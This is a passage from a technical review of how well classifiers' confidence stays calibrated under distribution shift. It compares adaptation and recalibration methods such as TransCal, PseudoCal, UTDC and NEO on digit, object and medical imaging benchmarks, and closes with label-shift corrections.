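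Eastwood and colleagues report averages with and without translation because translation breaks the assumption that the last layer can stay fixed. Bottom-up training also seems to make results worse on translated digits, since ordinary Feature Restoration reached 76.7% accuracy and an ECE of 18.8%. A likely reason is that the first layers still detect the right edges in a moved digit, only in different places, so BUFR's first passes change layers that were already working.

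AdaBN has a similar limit. On fog, it raised accuracy from 30.1% to 93.9% and lowered ECE from 26.4% to 3.5%. But it changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points on the four corruptions that rotate, resize, slant or move the digit. These corruptions change where the strokes are but have little effect on the average signal strength, which AdaBN corrects.

The full version of SHOT had the lowest average ECE on MNIST-C, 2.0%. On some corruptions, it was underconfident rather than overconfident. With changed brightness, for example, its ECE was 0.9%, higher than its error rate of 0.5%, which is possible only if some predictions are underconfident. SHOT's source training uses label smoothing, which discourages full confidence.

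### What the comparison can't settle

Matching every feature separately doesn't guarantee that the features match jointly. Eastwood and colleagues illustrate this with a rotation. Suppose two independent features follow the same bell curve, centred at zero, and the label depends only on whether the first is positive. A shift that rotates the pair by 90 degrees swaps the features and flips the sign of one, but each still follows the same bell curve. The histograms match, so the loss is zero and the method does nothing. The model now uses a feature unrelated to the label, so its accuracy falls to 50%, but its confidence stays the same. If its mean confidence were 95%, its ECE would be 45%.

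The sky shift may be a practical example. Matching the means, variances and correlations gave 29.8% accuracy there, compared with 15.3% for ordinary Feature Restoration, which matches more detailed histograms but not correlations. Both results varied a lot between runs, so the difference is uncertain. On most other shifts, matching histograms did better.

Eastwood and colleagues also used target labels to choose each method's learning rate from five values, ranging from 0.0001 to 1. The published figures don't show how much a worse choice would have raised ECE.

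The number of passes may also have favoured alignment. SHOT-IM made 150 passes. On CIFAR-100-C, its ECE was 32.9% after 150 passes but 13.8% when measured during a single pass. Feature Restoration's ECE changed much less, from 15.7% to 13.6%. There is no such comparison for EMNIST-DA, so part of SHOT-IM's high ECE on characters may come from training for too long.

The choice of benchmark also matters, because Eastwood and colleagues created both EMNIST-DA and BUFR. They included several shifts on which an unadapted network fails but which are simple to correct in principle. EMNIST-DA is therefore a good test of whether a method can repair early features. It is less informative about shifts that need new features, where Eastwood and colleagues' methods were less accurate than SHOT.

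### Re-centring only the final features

A newer alignment method needs no stored source data and no training. Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, studied vision transformers, a type of network that doesn't use batch normalisation. They found that corruption moves the final features of most images in a similar direction. NEO estimates this common movement and subtracts it before the last layer:

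raw scores = W(h − m) + b

Here h is the feature vector of an image, m is the average feature vector of the target images seen so far, and W and b are the last layer's unchanged weights and constants.

Subtracting the whole average makes sense only if the average on clean data was close to zero. Murphy and colleagues justify this assumption with neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in training, in which the features of each class gather around a single point and these points spread out evenly. With balanced classes and the usual training loss, in theory, these points are centred on zero, so any nonzero average must come from the shift.

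They tested the idea on 50,000 ImageNet photographs by comparing the features of each clean image with those of a noisy copy. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, averaged −0.44. Subtracting the average of the noisy features raised it to 0.49. Subtracting the true movement, which requires the clean images, gave almost the same result, 0.51.

Feature length affects confidence, and re-centring also reduced the average difference in length between the clean and noisy features from 4.33 to 3.64. Also correcting each class separately improved the features' direction further but increased the difference in length to 5.47. A correction that helps the network choose the right class could therefore still make its confidence worse.

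On ImageNet-C, NEO raised the accuracy of a medium-sized transformer from 55.6% to 59.2%, more than any of the seven methods it was compared with. Murphy and colleagues also measured calibration for three sizes of transformer on four datasets. With NEO, ECE was equal to or lower than the unadapted model's in nine of the 12 cases and higher in the other three. For the smallest transformer on ImageNet-C, NEO had the lowest ECE of all the methods they compared.

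Like AdaBN, NEO could treat a change in the mix of classes as a change in the recording process. But when Murphy and colleagues estimated the average from images of a single class, accuracy on the other 999 classes still rose by more than three points. They don't report how ECE changed in that test.

Correcting only the final features works less well in networks with batch normalisation. On ImageNet-C, NEO raised the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network from 23.7% to 25.7%, while TENT, which also updates the normalisation in earlier layers, reached 32.1%. Nado and colleagues had already found that, on CIFAR-10-C, updating the statistics in only the last normalisation layer gave worse results than no update. By that layer, errors from the earlier layers had already built up. BUFR starts with the earliest layers, which may be why it did so well on characters whose colours and textures had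 changed.

NEO has no published results on digits or characters, and other recent calibration studies also mostly use photographs. *MIRA* uses corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet images. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) measures ECE on the same kinds of images for two versions of a small repair module, one that stays fixed during use and one that entropy minimisation adjusts as images arrive. There seem to be no ECE results from 2025 or 2026 on EMNIST-DA or the original MNIST-C, so it isn't clear whether any newer method would have lower ECE than BUFR on either dataset.

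## Can confidence be corrected for the target without target labels?

An adapted network can make better predictions than before and still have the wrong confidence in them. In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues tested adaptation methods on Office-Home, a benchmark of 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, and the more accurate methods tended to have a higher ECE on the target. A developer may therefore want to keep the predictions and correct only the confidence. This would be fairly easy with target labels, but without them every correction rests on an assumption about how often the network is right on the target.

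### Why a temperature fitted on the source may not transfer

The usual way to choose the temperature, T, is to minimise the negative log-likelihood on labelled held-out source examples:

T* = argmin over T of −(1/n) Σᵢ ln softmax(zᵢ / T) at class yᵢ

Here zᵢ is the vector of raw scores for example i, and yᵢ is its true class. The best T depends on how large the scores are and on how often the top score belongs to the true class.

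Suppose a two-class network always gives the winning class a logit 4 higher than the other class, so its confidence is always 0.98. If it is right on 90% of source images, the temperature fitted there is 1.8, which lowers its confidence to 0.90. If it is right on only 70% of target images, the correct temperature for them is 4.7, and using the source temperature leaves it overconfident by 20 percentage points.

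In *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, Penso and Goldberger (2024) compared temperatures fitted with source labels and with target labels on nine Office-Home transfers. They used an adversarial adaptation method, which trains a network to produce source and target features that are hard to tell apart. The best temperature averaged 1.87 on source labels and 2.86 on target labels. The source temperature lowered average ECE from 31.3% to 16.8%, and the target temperature lowered it to 5.4%.

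A temperature fitted on source data can also make calibration worse. In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) trained a network on photographs of office objects from a good camera and tested it on pictures from Amazon's website. Temperature scaling raised ECE from 35.1% to 66.2%. The network was overconfident throughout, so its mean confidence must have risen from about 65% to 96%, although it was right only 30% of the time. They had just 74 source images for fitting the temperature. If a network classifies nearly all of such a small, easy set correctly, fitting tends to give a very low temperature, which raises the confidence of every prediction.

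### Weighting source images by their resemblance to the target

Importance weighting still fits the temperature on labelled source images, but it gives more weight to those that resemble the target. Under covariate shift, an image has the same label probabilities in both settings, so the expected loss on the target equals a weighted loss on the source:

E_target[loss] = E_source[w(x) × loss], where w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

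If a kind of image makes up 1% of the source and 4% of the target, its weight is 4.

These probabilities are unknown for real images, so developers train a discriminator, a second classifier that estimates the probability g(x) that an image came from the source. With equal numbers of source and target images, the weight is

w(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x)

A discriminator output of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, an output of 0.2 gives 4, and an output of 0.01 gives 99.

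Pampari and Ermon first tested the idea with weights they knew exactly. They mixed two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs in a ratio of 1 to 4 in the source and 4 to 1 in the target. ECE on the target was 13.4% without correction, 12.4% with an ordinary source temperature and 3.0% with a weighted one. A temperature fitted with target labels gave 2.7%, so the true weights removed almost all the error that a temperature could remove. When Pampari and Ermon added increasing noise to the weights, calibration eventually became worse than with no correction.

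A single badly estimated weight can have a large effect on the chosen temperature. Suppose a network classifies 100 labelled source images, each with a confidence of 0.9, and gets 90 right. The discriminator gives 99 of the images a weight of 1 and the last one a weight of 99, so that one image carries half the total weight. The weighted accuracy is 95% if the network classified that image correctly and 45% if it didn't, so the developer would choose very different temperatures depending on one label. The weight is also sensitive to small errors in the discriminator's output, since an output of 0.02 instead of 0.01 would have roughly halved it.

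Park and colleagues showed that if no true weight exceeds U, the squared error of the estimated weights can be up to 2(1 + U)⁴ times the discriminator's own squared error, which is 20,000 times for a largest weight of 9. This bound describes a worst case, but it explains why importance weighting works best when source and target are already similar. If the target contains a kind of image that the source lacks, no weighting of the source images can represent it.

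Both studies therefore estimated the weights from features on which source and target overlap more than they do in the raw images. This helped, but not reliably. Park and colleagues tested four transfers among MNIST, USPS (handwritten digits scanned from American mail) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each cell gives the target ECE:

| Transfer | Uncorrected | Source temperature | Weighted temperature | Weighted, with aligned features |
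|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| MNIST to USPS | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 33.9% | 28.6% | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |

Weighting alone did worse than an ordinary source temperature in two of the four transfers. With aligned features, weighting did better in all four, but the results varied between runs. From MNIST to SVHN, the average calibration error was 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Most MNIST digits had weights close to zero in this transfer, so the fit depended on a few images whose weights changed from run to run.

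Pampari and Ermon also estimated weights for a network adapted from MNIST to USPS. The weighted temperature lowered ECE from 20.6% to 13.0%. An ordinary source temperature lowered it to 19.6%, and one fitted with target labels lowered it to 4.2%. With known weights, the gap to the labelled result had been only 0.3 points.

### Limiting the largest weights

TransCal, the method of Wang and colleagues, is meant to make the weighted estimate more stable by raising every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. A λ of 1 keeps the original weights, and a λ of 0 makes all the weights equal, which gives ordinary source calibration. In the example with 100 images, a λ of 0.5 reduces the weight of 99 to about 10. The weighted accuracy is then 91% if the network classified that image correctly and 83% if it did not, compared with 95% and 45% under the original weights.

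TransCal then applies control variates, a standard statistical technique for reducing random variation. Correct weights should average 1 over the source, so an average above 1 in the sample suggests that chance has inflated the estimate. The first correction is

corrected error = estimated error − c × (average weight − 1)

where c is the covariance between the weighted error and the weight, divided by the variance of the weight. A second correction does the same with the share of correct source predictions. On one Office-Home transfer, from artwork to clip art, the two corrections together lowered ECE from 20.9% to 13.5% and its standard deviation between runs from 4.7 to 3.5 points.

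The method chooses λ and the temperature together by minimising the estimated target ECE. The search can therefore lower this estimate by choosing weights that make the model look well calibrated on the source images, even if those weights do not describe the target.

Later tests of TransCal gave conflicting results. Two studies, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Penso and Goldberger, included the same six Office-Home transfers, with slightly different adaptation methods and kinds of bins. On these transfers, calibration error averaged 13.2% with TransCal and 16.4% with a source temperature in Wang and colleagues' study, but 16.3% and 14.2%, respectively, in Penso and Goldberger's. Penso and Goldberger also used product photographs as the source. In those transfers, TransCal's temperatures were between 0.95 and 1.03, which left the confidence almost unchanged and the average error at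 about 34%.

Penso and Goldberger offer a reason for such failures. They sorted labelled source images into five groups by resemblance to the target, and found that the network was about equally accurate on all five but less accurate on the target images. Reweighting groups that have the same accuracy cannot reproduce the lower accuracy on the target. They show this for only one transfer, but it challenges the central premise of importance weighting, that target-like source images are as hard to classify as target images.

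### Making a labelled stand-in from target images

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *PseudoCal*, do without source data. Their method needs only the adapted network and unlabelled target images, so a developer can also use it after source-free adaptation. It works as follows:

1. The network predicts a class for every target image.
2. The method blends pairs of images with different predicted classes, using 65% of one and 35% of the other.
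3. It labels each blend with the class that the network predicted for the 65% image.
4. The network classifies the blends, and some of its answers differ from these labels.
5. The developer fits a temperature on the blends as if the labels were true, then uses it on the real target images.

When a temperature is fitted, correct predictions lower it and wrong ones raise it, so the result depends on the balance between them. A set of blends with about the same pattern of right and wrong answers as the real images should therefore give about the same temperature, even if the individual labels are wrong.

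The patterns match only if the target images form clusters, with each class mostly in its own cluster and the network's decision boundaries running through the gaps. Images near a boundary are then the most likely to be misclassified and the most likely to change predicted class when 35% of another image is blended in.

This fails if the network gives a whole cluster the wrong class, such as when it classifies a tight cluster of fives as threes. Blending rarely changes those answers, so they count as correct in the stand-in, and the fitted temperature is too low. The blending ratio also matters, because if the main image made up 99% of each blend, almost no answers would change and the network would look nearly perfect. Hu and colleagues used 65% throughout.

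They tested the method after several kinds of adaptation. The table shows two of them on Office-Home and on part of DomainNet, a larger collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. ATDOC trains the network on its own predicted labels, while BNM rewards predictions that are confident and spread across the classes. Each cell gives the average target ECE:

| Dataset and adaptation | Uncorrected | Source temperature | TransCal | PseudoCal | Temperature from target labels |
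|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, ATDOC | 11.8% | 7.7% | 14.7% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| Office-Home, BNM | 26.8% | 19.4% | 14.8% | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| DomainNet, ATDOC | 8.2% | 7.5% | 23.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| DomainNet, BNM | 24.3% | 15.6% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 2.2% |

ATDOC and BNM reached almost the same accuracy on each dataset, but PseudoCal came much closer to the labelled result after ATDOC than after BNM. This may be because BNM pushes even misclassified images away from the decision boundaries, so blending images no longer reveals the errors.

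Correcting confidence without target labels can make calibration worse. On DomainNet, TransCal cut ECE by three quarters for one network but nearly tripled it for another of similar accuracy. Without those labels, a developer couldn't have told which had happened.

### Fitting confidence to an estimate of target accuracy

Unsupervised Target Domain Calibration (UTDC), the method of Penso and Goldberger, makes use of the fact that calculating ECE doesn't require knowing which individual predictions are right. It requires only the accuracy in each bin. The method needs labelled held-out source images and unlabelled target images, and has four steps:

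1. It estimates the network's overall accuracy on the target.
2. It sorts the source predictions by confidence into 15 bins of equal size and measures the accuracy in each.
3. It multiplies each of those accuracies by the ratio of estimated target accuracy to source accuracy.
4. It sorts the target predictions into 15 bins in the same way and searches for the temperature that brings each bin's confidence closest to its estimated accuracy.

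If source accuracy is 90% and estimated target accuracy is 60%, the ratio of target to source accuracy is two-thirds. A source bin with 99% accuracy then gives an estimate of 66% for the matching target bin, and a bin with 75% accuracy gives an estimate of 50%.

The simplest way to carry out the first step is to set a confidence threshold so that the share of source predictions above it equals the source accuracy. The share of target predictions above the same threshold is the estimate of target accuracy. This fails when a shift lowers accuracy but leaves confidence high, because the same share of predictions still exceeds the threshold. Penso and Goldberger mostly used another technique, which alters the source images in 50 ways, such as by blurring or cropping them, and fits a line relating the network's accuracy on each altered set to how far its features have moved. The line then gives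 an estimate of accuracy on the target.

On the nine Office-Home transfers, UTDC had an average ECE of 8.0%, compared with 16.8% for a temperature fitted on source data and 5.4% for one fitted on target labels. Replacing UTDC's estimate of target accuracy with the true value lowered its ECE to 7.2%. The same change made a larger difference on VisDA, a benchmark of computer-generated and real images of objects, where it lowered the calibration error, measured with equal-count bins, from 7.8% to 2.3%. A temperature fitted on all the target labels reached 2.0%, so on VisDA knowing the overall accuracy was almost as useful for fitting a temperature as having every label.

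UTDC also assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion in every bin. The earlier example with four kinds of input breaks this assumption, because accuracy fell at one confidence level and rose at the other. Overall accuracy didn't change, so UTDC's ratio would be 1. The temperature would therefore stay the same, and the ECE would remain at 8%.

UTDC's results on real images were also less uniform than the averages suggest. With one adaptation method, on the transfer from product pictures to ordinary photographs, its calibration error was 18.6%, compared with 15.9% for the uncorrected network and 10.9% for an ordinary source temperature.

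### Matching estimated correctness at each confidence level

The corrections so far do not change the predicted classes. Dong and colleagues instead train the network with an expectation consistency loss, which can change them. They derive the loss from their theorem that accuracy at a given confidence level stays the same under covariate shift only if the inputs at that level are, on average, equally easy in the source and target data. Training needs labelled source data and unlabelled target data at the same time.

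Since the true difficulty of an input is unknown, they train a small extra output on the network's features to estimate the probability that its prediction is correct. This output learns from source labels, which show where the network was right and wrong. The method then groups predictions by confidence and compares the average estimates:

L = Σⱼ wⱼ × |r̄_source,ⱼ − r̄_target,ⱼ|

Here r̄ is the average estimated correctness in bin j, and wⱼ is the share of target predictions in that bin. Suppose that, at a confidence of 0.9, the average is 0.90 for source images and 0.75 for target images. If that bin holds 40% of the target predictions, it adds 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the loss. Training reduces the difference by moving images of similar estimated difficulty to similar confidence levels. It also keeps the usual classification loss on source labels, so the network can't lower the new loss without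 learning to classify.

To make the loss trainable, the method uses bins with soft edges, like the histograms in Feature Restoration. It also keeps running averages for each bin, because a single batch of 100 leaves too few images in each. Computing the loss on each batch separately generally made training less stable and calibration worse.

The weak point is the extra output, which is trained with source labels only and so may overestimate correctness on the target for the same reasons that the network is overconfident there. If the extra output and the network's confidence both average 0.9 on a group of target images that the network gets right only 60% of the time, the loss is zero but the network remains 30 points overconfident. The method also assumes covariate shift.

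### Using target inputs to shape a Bayesian network

In *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Chan, Alaa and colleagues (2020) start from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. After training, this distribution is called the posterior. The network averages the predictions from several sets of weights drawn from the posterior, so disagreement between those predictions lowers its confidence.

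In an ordinary Bayesian classifier, unlabelled inputs don't affect the posterior, because they contain no evidence about which weights give the right labels. Chan and colleagues give them an effect by treating each input's origin as a rough label for how confident the network should be, high for source inputs and low for target inputs. They add a term to the training loss that favours posteriors whose predictions vary more on the target. The method approximates the posterior with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network for each prediction. They applied it to prognostic models for prostate cancer that are transferred between patient populations.

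This correction makes sense when the target is harder than the source and the network hasn't become less confident accordingly. But it could make calibration worse if the target is easier, for example because a better scanner produces clearer images. Knowing where an input comes from also isn't enough to work out how much less confident the network should be. The size of the reduction depends on the strength of the extra term, which a developer would have to choose without target labels.

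### A comparison on three digit collections

In 2026, Dong and colleagues compared several of these methods on MNIST, USPS and SVHN, using one dataset as the target and the other two combined as the source. They also included distributionally robust learning, which trains a network to perform as well as possible in the worst case. The results below show the average ECE over ten runs with LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s.

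| Method | MNIST as target | USPS as target | SVHN as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 27.3% | 22.9% | 61.9% |
| Source temperature scaling | 27.7% | 22.7% | 61.3% |
| TransCal | 26.9% | 21.8% | 63.7% |
| Distributionally robust learning | 22.3% | 15.5% | 23.7% |
| PseudoCal | 9.1% | 8.9% | 52.4% |
| Expectation consistency loss | 8.5% | 8.1% | 21.5% |
| Calibration with target labels | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

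Source temperature scaling and TransCal made almost no difference. The network was probably close to calibrated on the source already, so a temperature fitted there had little to correct.

On MNIST and USPS, the ECE of PseudoCal and the expectation consistency loss differed by less than one point in all six cases, including those with two larger networks. PseudoCal was ahead in one case. Accuracy with the expectation consistency loss changed by less than 1.5 points in these cases, so the lower ECE came mostly from better confidence estimates.

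The methods differed much more clearly on SVHN. Its digits are colour photographs, often with parts of neighbouring numbers in view, while the source digits are neat handwriting. If LeNet-5 was overconfident throughout, an uncorrected ECE of 61.9% means it was right at most 38% of the time. The same reasoning puts the largest network's accuracy below 20%, compared with about 10% for guessing. At that level, the network's predicted classes no longer follow the real clusters, so PseudoCal's blends have little connection to the network's true errors. The expectation consistency loss did better, but its advantage over distributionally robust learning was only two to four points across the three networks.

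The methods ranked in the same order on a larger task, in which a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs classified sketches. ECE was 55.8% without correction, 32.7% with TransCal, 15.7% with PseudoCal, 12.9% with the expectation consistency loss and 1.5% with target labels.

Dong and colleagues were testing their own method in this comparison, and in each earlier study, its own method also did best on average. TransCal, for example, did best in the study that introduced it but far worse in some later ones. The 2026 comparison did not include UTDC, so UTDC's ECE on these digits is unknown.

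### What the gap to the labelled result means

When MNIST was the target, calibrating with target labels reduced ECE from 8.5% to 0.3%, which is about as low as chance variation allows on a test set of MNIST's usual size. The network could therefore be calibrated almost perfectly on these digits, but the label-free methods lacked the information to do it.

Part of the gap may also arise because the labelled benchmark in this comparison trained with a smooth version of ECE computed on target labels, which gives it more freedom than temperature scaling, where only one number is fitted. The Office-Home results allow a fairer comparison, because UTDC and the labelled benchmark both fitted a single temperature. The gap there was 2.6 points, with 8.0% for UTDC and 5.4% for the labelled benchmark. No single temperature would be likely to remove the remaining 5.4%.

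A developer who knew the network's overall accuracy on SVHN could have reduced ECE to zero by using that accuracy as the confidence of every prediction. The best label-free correction left an ECE of 21.5%, which shows how poorly it estimated correctness on images so unlike the source.

A better algorithm can't close this gap in every case. Two targets can have the same unlabelled images, unlike any in the source, but different labels, so that the network is right on 90% of the images in one target and 50% in the other. A label-free method gives the same confidences for both because its inputs are the same. Its mean confidence must therefore differ from the accuracy by at least 20 points in at least one of them, and ECE is never smaller than that difference. The covariate shift assumption rules out such a pair only for images that also occur in the source.

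## What happens to calibration on medical images from other hospitals and scanners?

A classifier used at a new hospital often still ranks patients well, but its probabilities can become unreliable. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 document this for models used without adaptation to the new site. There is much less evidence on whether adaptation corrects the probabilities, because most adaptation studies report accuracy but not calibration.

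### Twenty moves between hospitals

Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested how well calibration carries over between the five hospitals in Camelyon17 for eight foundation models, which are large networks that learn general-purpose features from huge image collections. Seven learned from tissue images and one, CLIP, from ordinary pictures on the web. Koyun kept each network fixed, trained a logistic regression classifier on its features using labelled patches from one hospital, and tested the classifier on each of the other four without adapting it. Using each hospital in turn as the source gives 20 directed pairs of source and target.

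Every hospital contributed 20,000 patches, exactly half of them with tumour. ECE here measures the calibration of the predicted probability of tumour rather than of the confidence in the predicted class.

Koyun used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the classifiers separate tumour patches from healthy ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen tumour patch gets a higher tumour score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Classifiers trained on all 14,000 labelled patches from the source hospital had average AUROCs on other hospitals' patches ranging from 0.885 for CLIP to 0.996 for the best pathology model.

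Koyun then averaged the results for each hospital and calculated the standard deviation of the five averages:

| Measure | Spread across target hospitals | Spread across source hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.043 | 0.020 |
| AUROC | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Calibration error (ECE) differed by several percentage points between target hospitals, but the ranking of patches hardly changed. The choice of target hospital affected ECE about twice as much as the choice of source hospital.

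Calibration can worsen while AUROC stays the same, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a darker stain adds 1 to every patch's raw score for tumour. A patch that would have received a tumour probability of 0.50 now receives 0.73, although it is no more likely to contain tumour. The order of the patches doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC, and a hospital that checked only AUROC would miss the error.

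But the two spreads are not quite comparable. Most of the AUROCs were close to 1, so they had little room to vary, and even a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order. Five hospitals are also a small sample.

Koyun also fitted a temperature on held-out patches from the source hospital and applied it to the target. This made target ECE worse in 16% of cases. On four other transfers it made ECE worse in 61% of cases, but there the meaning of the positive label changed along with the images. In one, the classifier learned to distinguish two kinds of polyp and then had to detect tumour in lymph nodes. AUROC on these four transfers was close to 0.5.

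A likely reason for the difference is that most of the classifiers Koyun trained on the benchmark's six main datasets were underconfident on their own source data, so the fitted temperature usually raised their confidence. That improves calibration if the predictions are still mostly right at the new site, and worsens it if they are little better than guesses.

The effect of adding labelled source data followed a similar pattern. Between hospitals, increasing it from 140 to 14,000 patches raised target ECE in only 10 of 160 combinations of model and hospital pair, and eight of those ten involved CLIP. On the transfers with different labels, more source data raised ECE in 28 of 32 combinations. Across both groups, ECE usually rose when AUROC on the target was below about 0.85 and rarely when it was higher. These results concern labelled source data, so they don't predict the effect of more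 unlabelled target data.

PRISM doesn't establish which foundation model is best calibrated. On three of its other datasets, Koyun varied the regularization strength of the logistic regression. The models' AUROC ranking stayed much the same (average Kendall's tau of 0.82), but their ECE ranking became almost unrelated to the original (0.02). Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network lowered average ECE by 0.039 with full training data and barely changed AUROC. Both classifiers used the same features, so much of the calibration error came from the logistic regression.

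### The same slides on a different scanner

The hospitals in Camelyon17 differ in staining, scanners and patients at the same time. Researchers can isolate the scanner's effect by digitising the same glass slides on several machines. The tissue, stain and correct labels then stay fixed, so this is a pure measurement shift.

*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 14 foundation models under a change of scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with identical slides in which calibration changed with the scanner even where AUROC stayed largely stable. Larger models and models trained on more data were not reliably more robust.

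Its own remedy is to train small additions to a foundation model so that matching pieces of tissue get similar features whatever the scanner or stain. This needs no diagnostic labels, but it needs images of the same tissue from several scanners and stains, which a hospital with one scanner doesn't have.

### Calibrating with pictures of textures

Roschewitz and colleagues looked for calibration methods that hold up under realistic shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical:

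| Medical task | What differs in the new setting |
|---|---|
| Breast density on mammograms | Scanner |
| Disease or no finding on chest X-rays | Scanner, patients and prevalence |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs | Camera, patients and prevalence |
| Tumour in lymph node patches (Camelyon17) | Staining |

The most effective correction for a single model was to fit a temperature on the labelled source images set aside for calibration, combined with about a tenth as many pictures of textures. The textures have nothing to do with the task, so the developer labels each one with an equal probability for every class.

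Suppose a two-class network has the same high confidence on every image and is right on 90% of 1,000 source images. Ordinary temperature scaling on these images lowers its confidence to 0.90. Adding 100 texture images to the fitting data, for which neither class is a better answer, lowers the best-fitting confidence to (900 + 50) / 1,100 = 0.86. If the network is right 80% of the time at a new hospital, its overconfidence there falls from ten points to about six, but it becomes about four points underconfident on source images.

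In experiments on eight datasets, the corrections that used textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight, but on several they made calibration on the source data noticeably worse. Once textures were included, the choice of correction mattered little. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data.

Textures lower the network's confidence by an amount that does not depend on the new hospital. This correction works because networks are usually overconfident under shift, but it would worsen calibration at a site where the network was already underconfident.

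The result reversed for ensembles, which averaged the predictions of three models: adding textures often made calibration under shift worse, including on the mammograms, the retinal photographs and Camelyon17. Averaging already lowers confidence where the models disagree, so adding textures may lower it too far. Fitting an ordinary temperature to each model before averaging worked better. Fitting one temperature after averaging gave better calibration on most source test sets but worse calibration under shift.

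Roschewitz and colleagues found models that started from a foundation model to be better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, with every correction they applied. A separate test indicated that the advantage came from pretraining rather than model size. The pretrained models still benefited from calibration with textures, and ensembles of them were the best calibrated overall.

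None of these methods uses unlabelled target data, so a developer can apply them before knowing which hospital will use the model. They are also a useful baseline for adaptation. If an adapted model has a higher ECE than a source model calibrated with textures, the target images have not helped its calibration.

The calibration method with the lowest ECE on source data may not be the best on external data, which makes it harder to choose between methods. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods on source data and on external datasets for each of eight models that combine images and text. On retinal images, the two rankings were unrelated or partly reversed for most models. The rankings were more similar under some milder shifts.

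### When the disease is rarer at the new hospital

PRISM kept tumours equally common at every hospital so that differences in ECE would not reflect how common tumours were. Most tumour patches in Camelyon17 come from two or three slides per hospital, so when Koyun divided the data with no slide in more than one subset, the share of tumour patches ranged from 0.1% to 83%.

Class balance also differs between real hospitals. *Source‐free domain adaptation for multi‐institutional chest X‐ray images* (Kim, Lee and Cho, 2026) used chest X-rays from seven sites. The source site had equal numbers of tuberculosis and normal images, while the six target sites had between 1.8 and 11.4 normal images for each tuberculosis image.

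A change in prevalence alone is a label shift, so it breaks the covariate shift assumption. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of people with tuberculosis and 20% of people without it. The source hospital has 1,000 people in each group. The new hospital has 100 people with tuberculosis and 1,000 without.

| X-ray | Classifier's probability of tuberculosis | True share at the source | True share at the new hospital |
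|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0.80 | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 80 of 280 (29%) |
| No shadow | 0.20 | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 20 of 820 (2%) |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated at the source. At the new hospital, the same shadow means a 29% chance of tuberculosis instead of 80%, so P(y|x) has changed.

Accuracy, AUROC and top-label ECE wouldn't reveal the problem. Accuracy is 80% at both hospitals. AUROC is 0.80 at both, because it compares a random person with tuberculosis to a random person without it, and so doesn't depend on how common the disease is. Top-label ECE stays at zero, because the classifier's confidence is always 0.8 and it is right 80% of the time. But the predicted probability of tuberculosis is wrong by 26 percentage points on average, and the risk for a patient with a shadow would be greatly overestimated.

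If the developer knows how common each class is at the new hospital, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new pₖ = wₖpₖ / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ, where wₖ = (target share of class k) / (source share of class k)

The share of people with tuberculosis falls from 50% to 9%, so the weight for tuberculosis is 0.09 / 0.50 = 0.18, and the weight for everyone else is 0.91 / 0.50 = 1.82. Reweighting changes a predicted probability of 0.80 to 0.18 × 0.80 / (0.18 × 0.80 + 1.82 × 0.20), or about 0.28, which is the true share of people with that prediction who have tuberculosis.

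*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) simulated a similar change in class frequencies, from an even split between two classes to 20% and 80%. Even the exact class probabilities for the source data had to be corrected for the target data. Recalibrating with estimated weights worked almost as well as using the true weights.

Developers can estimate the weights without target labels, from how often the classifier predicts each class. In the example it predicts tuberculosis for 80% of people who have the disease and 20% of people who don't. At the new hospital it does so for 280 of 1,100 people, or 25.5%. If q is the prevalence there, then

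0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.255

which gives q = 9%, the right answer. Besides correcting the probabilities, the weights can serve to retrain the classifier, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes.

The estimate fails if the images change as well. Suppose the new hospital's X-ray machine makes the classifier detect a shadow in 30% of people without tuberculosis instead of 20%. The classifier would then predict the disease for 380 people, and the same equation would give a prevalence of 24%. A developer who looked only at the predictions couldn't tell whether the machine was different or more people had the disease.

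### LaSCal

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, used such weights to estimate calibration error itself. For each class and each range of scores, they estimate how often the class is correct on the target:

estimated share = weight × (share of source examples that have the class and the score) / (share of target examples that have the score)

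In the tuberculosis example, 40% of source examples have both tuberculosis and a score of 0.8, and 25% of target examples have that score. The estimated probability of tuberculosis among those target examples is 0.18 × 0.40 / 0.25, or 29%, whereas the classifier predicts 80%. The difference is the estimated calibration error at that score, calculated without target labels.

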